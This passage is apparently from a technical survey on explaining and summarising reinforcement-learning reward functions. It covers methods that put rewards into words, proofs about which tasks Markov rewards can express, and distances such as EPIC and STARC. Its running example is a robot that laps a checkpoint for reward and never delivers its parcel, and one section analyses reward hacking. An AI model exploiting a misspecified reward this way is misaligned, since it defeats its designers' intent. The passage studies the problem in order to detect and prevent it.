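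A chart explains one choice in one state, but an agent may make thousands of choices. To combine explanations across choices, MacGlashan and colleagues measure each term's influence, meaning how much the agent's action would change without that term. Removing the checkpoint term would make the delivery robot deliver, while removing either of the other terms would not change its action. When actions vary continuously, they estimate how much removing a term would shift the next small adjustment to the action. They then convert the results into shares that they can plot over an episode or average over training.

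They applied this to a simulated two-legged robot on an obstacle course, with one reward term for moving forward and another that penalises falling. In one recorded run, the forward term had more influence almost throughout. The falling penalty had more influence when the robot was about to fall into a pit, and again when it got stuck and could only stand or fall, but an average over the run would not show either moment.

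Early in training, the penalty had the most influence, and in many episodes the robot hardly moved. MacGlashan and colleagues suspected that the penalty was discouraging exploration, so they started its weight at 0.01 and raised it gradually to 1. The robots then made significantly more progress early in training, which supports their explanation.

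## Putting a reward into words

Almost anyone can read a sentence, but a chart of reward terms is useful only to people who know what the bars mean. Putting a reward into words involves choosing what to say and then how to phrase it. The content may come from the text of the reward, from a policy that a planner has computed, or from observed behaviour. A person, a template or a language model can do the phrasing.

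What a reader can predict depends heavily on where the content came from. Take the delivery robot with γ = 0.95 and a safe circuit. A summary based on the text of its reward might read:

> The robot gets 10 for delivering its parcel and 1 for each lap past the checkpoint.

Someone who had solved the problem first could write:

> The robot will drive laps forever instead of delivering its parcel, because endless laps are worth 20 and a delivery is worth 10. It would deliver if the discount factor γ were below 0.9, or if more than about 5.3% of laps ended in a breakdown.

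| Question | Summary of the text | Summary after solving |
|---|---|---|
| What will the robot do? | A quick reader would wrongly guess that it delivers | It laps for ever |
| What if γ were 0.8? | No answer without a calculation | It delivers |
| What if 10% of laps ended in a breakdown? | No answer without a calculation | It delivers |
| What if the robot came back for a new parcel after each delivery? | It delivers every time, since 10 is more than 1 | A reader would wrongly expect laps |
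| What did the designers want? | Probably deliveries | Hard to tell |

An engineer who knows the robot is meant to deliver parcels could spot the fault immediately from the solved summary. But the summary is less useful once the task changes, because most of it describes one environment.

### Templates filled in from the optimal policy

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, explain recommended actions with fixed sentences. The content comes from the optimal policy, which a planner has to compute beforehand. For each state s, their system calculates λ(s), the expected number of visits to s under that policy, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is then

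V = Σ λ(s) · r(s), summed over all states s.

The basic template is that an action "is likely to take you to" some situation about λ times. For the delivery robot, the system could write that lapping is likely to take it past the checkpoint about 20 times, more than any other action would.

In fact, the robot would keep passing the checkpoint forever, and 20 is the discounted count. Khan and colleagues suggest thinking of 1 − γ as the chance that the process stops after each step. If the robot had a 5% chance of being switched off after each lap, it would drive 20 laps on average.

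One true sentence of this kind doesn't justify a choice, because a worse action may also lead to some rewarding situation more often than any other. The system therefore looks for the smallest set of sentences that proves the action is best:

1. For every value that a reward term can take, multiply the value by the expected number of times the agent will receive it. These products add up to the value of the best action.
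2. Rank the products by how much the total would fall if the reader assumed the worst possible reward in place of the real one.
3. Include products from the top of the ranking until the total beats the value of every other action, even with all the omitted ones at their worst.

The robot's laps alone contribute 20, more than the 10 for delivering, so one sentence is enough, though it doesn't mention the delivery the robot gives up. If a reader asks why the robot doesn't deliver, the system fills in the same sentence for delivering, and the reader learns that delivering would take the robot past the checkpoint 0 times. The method of Juozapaitis and colleagues, who use the same name for their explanations, would include the lost delivery because it compares the two actions term by term.

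Khan and colleagues tried their system on two problems. In one, it recommends courses to university students, using transition probabilities from the records of 14,000 earlier students. In the other, it decides when to prompt a person with dementia who is washing their hands, and explains its decisions to the carer. The course problem has 117 million states but only four possible sentences, because the reward has two terms with two values each. One sentence was enough in 134 of the 182 states they tested, and the other 48 needed two. The handwashing problem has 19 possible sentences, and the system never needed more than six. It generally needed more sentences when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best.

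The templates also show how phrasing can make correct content misleading. If the best action leads to a situation more often than any other action but less than twice as often, the sentence ends with "as high as any other action". A reader would take that for a tie, even if the numbers were 9 and 5.

In the user study, 37 computer science students each saw five course recommendations, three with explanations from the system and two with explanations from human advisors. In 59% of cases, the students understood the system's explanation without needing other information, and in 71% they thought it had helped them decide. They initially disagreed with 26 of the system's 111 recommendations, and the explanation changed their minds about nine of these. When the researchers asked which explanations were most convincing, 57% of students chose both kinds together, 32% the advisors' alone and 11%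 the system's alone.

This is fairly weak evidence of understanding, because the study recorded opinions and had no group that saw recommendations without explanations. An explanation can persuade students without helping them predict the next recommendation. The complaints may be more informative. Many students wanted advice that considered their interests, their career plans and the difficulty of the courses, none of which was in the reward. A correct explanation of this reward couldn't include these factors, but it helped people notice that they were missing.

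### Comparing a plan with its alternatives

In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd and colleagues explain a whole plan instead of a single action. Their example is a robot that drives through a building and minimises a weighted sum of travel time, expected collisions and intrusion into private areas. The explanation's content again comes from planning, but the planner has to solve several problems. For each objective, it looks for another plan that does noticeably better on that objective and is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan is better on one objective without being worse on another.

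A template then states what the robot would gain from the alternative, what it would lose, and that the gain isn't worth the loss. For example, the robot might reject a route that is five minutes shorter because it would mean 0.4 more collisions on average. If no plan does better on an objective, the explanation is that the current value is the best possible.

Sukkerd and colleagues report intrusion as the number of locations the robot will enter at each level of intrusiveness, such as five where it is not intrusive and two where it is somewhat intrusive. Intrusion has no natural unit, so a total of, say, 7 penalty points would mean nothing to a reader.

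In this style, the delivery robot's explanation would be: "I could deliver the parcel by leaving the circuit. However, I would then pass the checkpoint 0 times instead of 20. I decided not to do that because the delivery is not worth the lost laps." A reader learns that the robot gave up this delivery and that 20 laps earn it more reward than one parcel. Anyone who disagrees with that trade-off can tell that the reward is wrong without seeing its weights.

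To test the explanations, the researchers recruited 106 people online and excluded seven who gave invalid answers. They told each participant the price of a unit of time, collision risk and intrusion, and asked whether the robot's proposed route was the best one at those prices. Everyone saw the route and its estimated consequences, and half also saw one to three alternatives with explanations.

The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.8. If people were right half the time without them, they would be right about 79% of the time with them. People did worse when the robot's priorities differed from their own, with odds about 2.7 times lower, but they were no less confident.

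This study measured correct answers, so it is stronger evidence than the students' opinions. However, the explanations may have partly revealed the answer. When the proposed route was not the best, one of the alternatives on the screen may have been better, and a participant could see this by adding up its costs. That skill is useful for supervising a robot, but it doesn't require understanding what the robot would do in another building.

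### Telling people which reward they have missed

Sometimes the person, rather than the agent, is acting on the wrong reward. RARE, a method by Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, lets a robot infer which part of the reward its human partner doesn't know about and tell them. It assumes that the robot has the true reward, and that the person plans well but with some of the reward terms missing. It works as follows:

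1. Compute the best policy for every possible subset of the reward terms.
2. Watch the person and calculate how probable their actions would be under each of these policies. The subsets that make the actions most probable are the best guesses about what the person knows.
3. Simulate the person's likely policy to the end of the task, to see how it turns out.
4. Add one missing term at a time, simulate the policy for each larger subset, and find the term that would improve the outcome most.
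5. Interrupt if the expected benefit is worth the interruption. A template names the person's action, the failure it will lead to and the reward term responsible.

The phrasing is fixed, while the content comes from the reward, several computed policies and the person's behaviour.

Suppose γ = 0.95, the circuit is safe, and a person steering the delivery robot by remote control heads straight for the customer. This would be the best choice if only deliveries earned reward. With both terms, or with the checkpoint term alone, the best choice would be to lap the circuit. RARE would infer that the person doesn't know the checkpoint earns reward and would notify them that it does.

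RARE's diagnosis could be wrong in two ways. The person may know both numbers but compare 10 with 1 without working out what endless laps are worth. RARE attributes the mistake to missing knowledge of the reward, so its explanation would repeat what they already know. Or the person may be right that parcels matter more, in which case the robot's explanation would justify a faulty reward.

The method also doesn't account for people who believe in a reward that doesn't exist, as Tabrez and colleagues acknowledge. The number of subsets, and so of policies, doubles with each added term, from eight for three terms to more than a million for twenty.

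In their experiment, 26 people each worked with a robot arm to solve a version of Sudoku with coloured blocks on a 6 × 6 board. If a person picked a block that would make the puzzle impossible to finish, the robot interrupted before they placed it. In one group, the robot warned only that the move would lead to failure. In a second group, it also explained which rule the move would eventually force them to break. People who made no such mistakes heard no warnings and formed a third group.

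Of the ten people who received only a warning, eight went ahead and lost the game. Only two of the ten who also received a reason did. The researchers hadn't expected this difference, but it is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02, Fisher's exact test). People in the warning-only group wrote that they hadn't trusted the robot because it gave no reasons. Of the two who lost despite the reason, one hadn't taken in what the robot said, and the other had started to see it as a competitor.

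The result supports giving reasons with warnings, but I don't think the experiment tests whether RARE can find a missing reward term. The researchers taught everyone the rules beforehand and checked their understanding with practice puzzles. The participants probably knew both rules but failed to see that a block would cause trouble several moves later. If so, the robot helped them plan, which RARE assumes people can already do.

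### Explanations written by language models

Templates cover only the questions their designers thought of. *TalkToAgent* lets people ask questions in their own words and uses a language model to phrase the answers. The content of the answers comes from simulations of the trained agent and from the reward code, which a language model splits into named terms.

For example, someone may ask why the agent doesn't use a simple on-off controller. One language model classifies the question, and another writes code for the controller. A third checks that the code matches the request, and a fourth suggests corrections if it doesn't. A simulator then runs the agent and the controller from the same state and records each reward term over time, and a language model describes the resulting charts. People can also ask for a "more conservative" version of the agent, which the system produces by making the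 agent's actions change more gradually.

The researchers tested the system on an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. They wrote 90 questions and measured how often the system correctly identified a question's type. GPT-4.1 was right 97.5% of the time with a few worked examples in its instructions and 96.6% without. The smallest model they tried was right 88.7% of the time with examples and 85.0% without.

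These figures show that questions reach the right tool, but they don't measure whether the answers are correct. The researchers themselves judged the explanations, using a handful of examples.

Correct simulations can still produce a wrong answer if they are too short. At γ = 0.95, thirteen laps of the delivery robot's safe circuit are worth 9.7, and fourteen are worth 10.2. A language model given charts of only ten laps could describe them accurately and still wrongly report that delivering earns more.

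Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, explain an agent's actions from its behaviour alone and treat the reward as unknown. They fit a decision tree that imitates the agent. To explain an action, they list the tests on the path from the top of the tree to the leaf that gives the action. A language model then writes the explanation from a prompt containing these tests, a description of the environment and some examples.

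Zhang and colleagues' main test was a simulated search-and-rescue task in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some agents cleared rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first. The researchers were especially interested in ambiguous moments, when both kinds of agent would make the same move.

When its prompt included the tests from the tree, GPT-4 correctly identified the strategy of agents that explored first in 90% of these ambiguous moments. It was never right when the prompt instead included a sample of the agent's states and actions, or no information about its behaviour. In those cases it described the agent as clearing rubble, as one might expect from the description of a rescue task. Even with the tests, it identified the agent's immediate goal in only 35% of cases. Each figure comes from just 20 explanations.

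A language model that is told only that our robot delivers parcels might make the same kind of mistake and explain the robot's laps as a search for the address.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact. The model produced far fewer when given the tests from the tree than when given a sample of states and actions or no information about behaviour. The sample sometimes led to more hallucinations than no information did, perhaps because the model was more cautious when it had none.

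They then asked 29 people to predict an agent's next move, before and after reading an explanation. The table gives the odds of a correct prediction with the method's explanations, as a multiple of the odds with each alternative.

| Alternative | Its content | Its phrasing | Odds with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests from the tree, written out literally | Same as the method's | Template | 18 times as high |
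| Explanation based on sampled behaviour | Different | Language model | 14 times as high |
| No explanation | None | None | 4 times as high |

Both content and phrasing made a large difference. But the language model may have done more than rephrase the tests, since it could also use the task description to infer what the agent was trying to do. In the table, people appear to have predicted worse with the poorer explanations than with none. They made about as many correct predictions with a human expert's explanations as with the method's.

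People were poor judges of which explanations were good. Explanations based on sampled behaviour led to much worse predictions than the method's, but people liked them about as much. Some admitted in interviews that an explanation they liked didn't fit what the agent was doing. The statements people marked as false were also not significantly associated with the actual hallucinations. Models newer than GPT-4 may hallucinate less, but if readers can't detect false statements, their approval isn't evidence that an explanation is true.

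Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, train the explaining model itself. It writes an explanation based on the situation, without access to the agent's decision. Other language models then use the explanation to estimate how likely each possible decision is. The explaining model receives more reward when they assign a higher probability to the agent's actual decision. Hiding the decision prevents the explaining model from repeating it, but an explanation could still make a decision predictable for the wrong reason. For example, "The robot laps because the customer is out" would lead readers to expect laps, even though the robot laps for the checkpoint reward.

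All three methods explain behaviour or single decisions. Their evaluations don't test whether a language model can summarise a whole reward function well enough for someone to predict what an agent trained on it would do.

### From a description back to a reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, provide an indirect test of whether words can capture a reward function. In one comparison, a language model described a reward function in detail from its code, and another model wrote a new reward function from that description. If the new function ranks trajectories in the same order as the original, the description must have kept the important information.

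The researchers wanted to find out whether their own method, EARS, makes better use of such descriptions than asking a language model for a reward directly. EARS never runs an agent in the environment. It works in two stages:

1. Two language models, playing a person with a stake in the task and a facilitator, discuss what might matter. They agree on a few measurable features, write code for each, and guess the range of its total over a whole trajectory.
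2. EARS invents pairs of trajectories by drawing feature totals at random from these ranges. It selects pairs on which the weights that still seem possible disagree most, and that differ in at most two features. A language model reads the description and chooses the better trajectory in each pair, and EARS fits the weights to its choices.

For the delivery robot, one question might be whether 30 laps with no delivery are better than one delivery with no laps. If asked, the designers would presumably choose the delivery, but the robot's reward favours the laps, which earn 30 points before discounting. The designers can find this problem without any planning, because the question already includes the totals that a plan would produce.

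Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used simulations of pandemic policy, insulin treatment and motorway traffic, with two rewards for each. They scored each new reward by how well its ranking of 500 trajectories agreed with the original's. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Besides the detailed descriptions, they used ordinary ones meant to resemble what a careful person might write. The table covers five of the six rewards.

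| What the reward is for | Direct, ordinary description | Direct, detailed description | EARS, detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: strict, steady lockdowns | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin: low health risks | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: low cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: speed and safe distances | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic: speed only | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

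For the remaining reward, which balances lockdowns against infections, EARS scored 0.32 with the detailed description and direct prompting scored lower.

EARS helped most where direct prompting did badly, as with health risks. It had no advantage over direct prompting when speed was the only aim and the description was detailed. With the ordinary description, it did worse than direct prompting on the reward for speed and safe distances. It also requires far more calls to a language model. Each score is an average of three runs, and some results vary a lot between runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

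More detail in the description didn't reliably help direct prompting. A reward with a single aim was recovered from its description in words, but several rewards that combine aims weren't. The descriptions weren't necessarily bad. With the same detailed description of the health-risk reward, EARS scored 0.84 and direct prompting 0.21. Either the description contained most of what was needed and direct prompting used it badly, or the model that compared trajectories filled the gaps from its general knowledge of diabetes. Both methods scored low for speed and safe distances, so the problem could be the description or how the models interpreted it.

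The preferences in these experiments came from language models or from the original rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't know whether people could sensibly compare invented trajectories, some of which are physically impossible. They also didn't train agents on the new rewards, because of the computation it would take.

### Tasks that no reward can express

Some clear descriptions have no matching reward. Suppose the designers want the delivery robot to drive exactly three laps and then deliver. Whatever numbers they choose for the two rewards, either endless laps or an immediate delivery will be at least as good as this plan, so it can never be the only best plan.

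The robot's state is just "at the junction", so the reward can't depend on how many laps it has driven. If the designers add a lap counter to the state, they can restrict the reward to a delivery after the third lap.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that this kind of limit is general. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. They studied tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, and found tasks of each kind that no Markov reward can express.

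One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Always moving north is acceptable, and so is always moving east, but switching between them is not. If a reward made both policies optimal from every square, north and east would both be optimal moves everywhere. An agent that switched between them would do just as well, although the description rules this out.

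Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that determines whether a suitable reward exists and finds one if it does. Given a set of acceptable policies, it calculates how often each one visits every state, and does the same for the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action. It then searches for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same return and the others a lower return. The algorithm runs in polynomial time when the environment is finite and its dynamics are known. In tests on small random environments, there were almost always some tasks that no reward could express, and the share of such tasks tended to grow as the acceptable policies became less alike.

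They assume that the designers cannot change the state. Adding memory to the state, like the robot's lap counter, lets a reward express more tasks, but it also gives the agent more states to learn about.

They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them. Designers who want robots in two buildings to follow the same instruction may therefore need a different reward for each building.

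## Measuring whether a summary is faithful

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scored each rebuilt reward by whether it ranked trajectories in the same order as the original. They might have reached a different conclusion if they had compared the reward values or the behaviour each reward leads to.

### Numbers, rankings and behaviour

Let r be the full reward and r̂ the reward that a summary gives in its place. The simplest standard is agreement in numbers. The mean squared error is the average squared difference over some set of transitions:

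MSE = E[(r(s, a, s′) − r̂(s, a, s′))²].

Another standard is agreement in the ranking of policies. Two rewards with identical numbers always meet it, but so do two with different numbers if one is simply double the other. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π under r, and Ĵ(π) for its expected return under r̂. The summary reverses a pair of policies if

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π) < Ĵ(π′),

and the share of pairs that it reverses measures how unfaithful it is. The last standard is agreement in behaviour. Regret is the return, under the full reward, that an agent loses by acting on the summary:

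regret = J(π*) − J(π̂),

where π* is the best policy under r and π̂ the best under r̂.

These standards give different results even for the delivery robot. The full reward is 10 for a delivery and 1 for a lap, so with γ = 0.95 and a safe circuit, the robot should lap for ever.

| Summary | Mean squared error | Endless laps under the summary | Delivery under the summary | Behaviour | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
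| deliver 10, lap 0 | (0² + 1²)/2 = 0.5 | 0 | 10 | deliver | 10 |
| deliver 4, lap 3 | (6² + 2²)/2 = 20 | 60 | 4 | lap | 0 |

"Deliver 10, lap 0" has a fortieth of the error, but it leads the robot to earn only 10 of a possible 20, the least any policy can earn.

Rankings and regret agree here because the robot has only one choice to make. Suppose it can also give up, which ends the episode with a reward of 0, and a summary wrongly puts this reward at 12. A robot acting on the summary still laps, so the regret is 0, but the summary ranks giving up above delivering. If someone closed the circuit, the robot would give up and lose 10. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, use a similar example to show why good behaviour in one environment is weak evidence that a learned reward is correct.

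The mean squared error also depends on which transitions go into the average. If only one recorded transition in a thousand is a lap, the error of "deliver 10, lap 0" falls from 0.5 to 0.001, but the regret is still 10. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an error-regret mismatch and attributes it mainly to the agent moving away from the transitions in the data during training. A low enough error guarantees low regret, but how low the error must be depends on the data. For the robot, an error below about 0.12 guarantees the right behaviour if half the transitions are laps, but the error has to be below 0.00025 if only one in a thousand is.

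The right standard depends on what the summary is for. Lazzati and Metelli define a separate loss for each use of a reward. For planning, the loss is regret, and for judging how much better one trajectory is than another, it is the error in the difference between their returns. Endless laps beat a delivery by 10 under the robot's full reward and by 56 under "deliver 4, lap 3", but lose by 10 under "deliver 10, lap 0". The first summary gives the right behaviour but is worse for comparing these trajectories, with an error of 46 against 20 for the second.

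### EPIC

Computing regret requires finding the best policy for the summary and the best policy for the full reward, which may take too much computation. Gleave and colleagues therefore designed a distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), that compares two rewards without any planning or training.

1. Choose a distribution over states, a distribution over actions, and a coverage distribution, which determines how much each transition counts.
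2. Remove any potential shaping by replacing each reward with

   C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)],

   where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently.
3. Compute the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over the coverage distribution.
4. Turn it into the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for a perfect positive correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one.

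Step 2 works because a potential of Φ(s) lowers the reward of every transition out of s by the same amount. It lowers their average by that amount too, so subtracting the average cancels it. The term γr(s′, A, S′) cancels the potential of the next state in the same way. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling every reward makes no difference either.

If every combination of state, action and next state counts equally and every reward after the end is 0, the conversion turns the robot's rewards of 10 for a delivery and 1 for a lap into 1.89 and −1.89. It gives the same values for the shaped versions of this reward, such as 0 for a delivery and 0.5 for a lap.

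The EPIC distance from the full reward is 0.05 for "deliver 10, lap 0" and 0.33 for "deliver 4, lap 3". Only the closer summary makes the robot behave wrongly. EPIC doesn't use the dynamics, so this isn't a mistake in the method. If 10% of laps ended in a breakdown, "deliver 10, lap 0" would imply the right behaviour and "deliver 4, lap 3" the wrong one.

Gleave and colleagues prove that, when states and actions are finite and γ is below 1,

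regret ≤ 16K · ‖r‖ · (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ).

Here ‖r‖ is the overall size of the rewards. K is a number large enough that K times the coverage of any transition is at least the probability that either optimal policy makes that transition at any given step. If an optimal policy makes a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out, no such K exists and the guarantee fails. Otherwise the guarantee holds for any dynamics, but it is very loose. For "deliver 10, lap 0" it limits the regret to a little more than 600, although the robot can't lose more than 10.

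In practice the distance can be more informative than the guarantee. Gleave and colleagues tested the distance in a simulated maze, where an agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards by several methods, measured how far each was from the true reward, and then trained agents on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The distances in the table use transitions from random actions, an expert, or a mixture of both. Returns are under the true reward, and returns closer to zero are better.

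| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
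| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Of the four learned rewards, the two with small distances produced good agents in both mazes and the two with large distances produced bad ones. The researchers designed another reward, Mirage, to make the method fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random actions rarely reach that spot and the expert almost never does, so only the mixture revealed the error. A summary that is wrong about a single rare transition could pass the test in the same way.

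Gleave and colleagues also suggest that EPIC could help with explanation. If several learned rewards are close together under EPIC, an engineer could study one with interpretability tools and have some assurance about the rest.

### DARD and STARC

EPIC's averages include transitions that can't happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A formula gives a sensible reward for these, but a network's output is arbitrary because its training data included nothing similar. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) replaces the random next states with ones drawn from a model of the dynamics. The resulting distance, DARD, is still unaffected by shaping and scale.

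One experiment compared the two distances, EPIC and DARD, on a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. Agents trained on a reward learned from labels had a true return of 82.3, while agents trained on a reward learned from comparisons had only 32.8. On transitions from random actions, EPIC put the worse reward slightly closer to the true one (0.165, against 0.182 for the better reward). DARD ordered them correctly, with 0.064 for the worse reward and 0.050 for the better one. DARD's gap is small for such a large difference in return, so I would use it to order rewards but not to judge how good one is.

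DARD is only suitable if the dynamics will stay roughly the same. Wulfe and colleagues also found it unreliable when nearby transitions all have almost the same reward, because noise then dominates the comparison. They did not prove a limit on regret.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that DARD doesn't avoid impossible transitions completely. To convert the robot's reward for a delivery, for example, it needs the reward for a lap that ends the episode, which can't happen on a safe circuit. Their own family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), uses the dynamics to remove redistribution between an action's possible results as well as shaping. The procedure is:

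1. Pick any fixed policy and compute its value V(s) in every state, under the reward to be converted.
2. Replace each reward with the average of r(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the next states S′ that the action can lead to.
3. Divide the result by its overall size, so that scale doesn't matter.
4. Measure the ordinary distance between the two results.

With "always deliver" as the fixed policy, the junction's value is the delivery reward d. Step 2 changes the delivery reward to 0 and the lap reward l to l − 0.05d. The new lap reward is 0.5 for the full reward, −0.5 for "deliver 10, lap 0" and 2.8 for "deliver 4, lap 3". Dividing by size gives 1, −1 and 1, so "deliver 10, lap 0" is at the maximum distance of 2 from the full reward and "deliver 4, lap 3" is at distance 0. These distances match the regret exactly, as they must when there is only one choice to make.

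The guarantee is stronger than EPIC's. Suppose the summary ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Then, for some constant U that depends on the environment but not on the rewards,

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · (STARC distance).

There is also a constant L for which some such pair of policies loses at least L times the same product. The worst-case regret is therefore low if and only if the distance is small, and the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. The proofs assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that every state is reachable. They apply only to the environment whose dynamics were used to calculate the distance.

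A limit on regret based on the range, max J − min J, is more meaningful than one based on the size of the rewards. If you shape the robot's reward with a potential of 1,000 at the junction, a delivery gives −990 and a lap gives −49. EPIC's limit on regret becomes much larger, although the robot still can't lose more than 10.

EPIC has no lower limit of this kind. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance could have one that holds in every environment, because in some environments actions make no difference, so every policy has zero regret.

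Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the matching version of STARC, or 0.873 with a different measure of size. In a continuous robot-arm task they had to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimates were far too high. A shaped copy of the true reward, whose real distance is 0, was estimated at 0.90. The estimates still put the rewards in the right order, with 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward.

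STARC needs the value of a policy, and computing that can take nearly as much work as planning. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that this defeats the purpose of a direct comparison, and that EPIC and DARD need rewards for most transitions when there may be data for only a few. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Their alternative, SRRD, adds more averages to the conversion to make it less sensitive to missing transitions. They report that SRRD is better than the earlier distances for determining whether two learned rewards came from the same agent.

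### What a shortened summary may leave out

A summary that omits some terms of a reward is a simpler reward used in place of the full one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies when such a substitution is safe. It calls two rewards hackable if the rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. An unhackable summary can still give equal returns to policies that the full reward distinguishes.

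One of their examples is a robot that cleans some of the rooms in a house, where the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1 each. A summary that mentions only the attic and bedroom never reverses a pair, but one that mentions only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. Rounding can also reverse pairs. Replacing values of 1, 1.5 and 2 with 1 for every room is safe, but if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, it is worth more than the other two rooms together, and the rounded summary ranks it below them. Roughly, you can leave details out as long as all of them together matter less than any single detail you keep.

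In that example the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but when policies can act at random, almost no omission from a summary is safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that two rewards are unhackable over all stochastic policies only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

The reason is that expected return is linear in visit counts:

J(π) = Σ r(s, a) · F(s, a), summed over all states and actions,

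where F(s, a) is the discounted number of times that π takes action a in state s. Imagine each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. A reward then divides the space with straight, parallel contour lines, like a map of an even slope. The stochastic policies fill a whole region of the space. If two rewards have contour lines at different angles, the lines cross inside the region, and near a crossing there are always two policies that one reward ranks one way and the other the opposite way. To avoid this, the slopes must point in the same direction or one of them must be flat.

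The delivery robot with the option of giving up shows how it happens. Take the summary "1 for each lap", which leaves out deliveries.

| Policy | Return under the full reward | Return under the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Always lap | 20 | 20 |
| Always deliver | 10 | 0 |
| Always give up | 0 | 0 |
| Lap 90% of the time, otherwise give up | 6.2 | 6.2 |

Among the three policies that each repeat a single action, the summary changes the ranking only by creating a tie. But it ranks the random policy above delivering, which reverses their order under the full reward.

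The result still holds if we consider only policies within some fixed margin of the best, however small, or only policies that are nearly but not completely deterministic. It doesn't hold for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite problem. The policies in a finite set are separate points, so you can rotate a reward's contour lines until two policies tie without reversing the order of any pair. For every reward, there is therefore another that isn't constant and ranks the policies differently but reverses no pair.

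A summary must usually also preserve existing ties between policies, though it may create new ones. If the policies in a finite set all have different returns, some summary can create ties between them without making them all equal. However, the environment limits which ties a summary can create. In a problem with two states and four deterministic policies, Skalse, Howe and colleagues found a ranking for which a simpler reward could give equal returns to the two worst policies but not to the two in the middle.

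They concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a reversal even if no agent would use the policies involved or the difference in return is tiny. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement "clearly too restrictive" as a definition of a reasonable stand-in. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the same definition to just two policies, the best one under a repaired reward and a reference policy, and proves that the repaired reward doesn't reverse them. This suggests that a workable test for a summary is to list the policies its readers will need to compare and count only the reversals that would reduce return by more than a set amount.

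### Scoring a summary in words

None of these measures applies directly to a sentence. Suppose the summary is "the robot earns most for deliveries, with a small bonus for passing the checkpoint". To score it, you can give it to a second reader, either a person or a language model, who hasn't seen the reward. The reader can do one of two things:

- Rebuild the reward by writing a number for each transition, or code. You then compare the result with the original, using any of the standards above.
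- Predict choices, such as which of two trajectories has the higher return or what an optimal agent will do on a new circuit. The score is the share of correct answers.

One reader might write 10 and 1, which is perfect. Another might write 10 and 0.1, which makes endless laps worth only 2 and gives a regret of 10. Both readings fit the sentence, so the spread between readers indicates how vague the sentence is.

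Different summaries work better for the two tasks. A reader told "10 for a delivery, 1 for a lap" can rebuild the reward exactly, but may wrongly predict that the robot delivers. If the summary is instead "the robot laps for ever", the reader will predict correctly on this circuit, but can infer only that a delivery is worth no more than 20 laps.

A low score may also be the reader's fault. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried two methods on the same description of an insulin reward and got very different scores. Anyone who had tried only the worse method would have blamed the description. A high score can mislead too, because a reader who knows the subject may guess the reward without using the summary.

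Two extra runs with the same reader separate these explanations. In one, the reader gets the full reward in place of the summary, which shows the best that this reader can do. In the other, the reader gets only the description of the task, which shows how much they can guess. The summary's contribution is then

gain = (score with summary − score without) / (score with full reward − score without).

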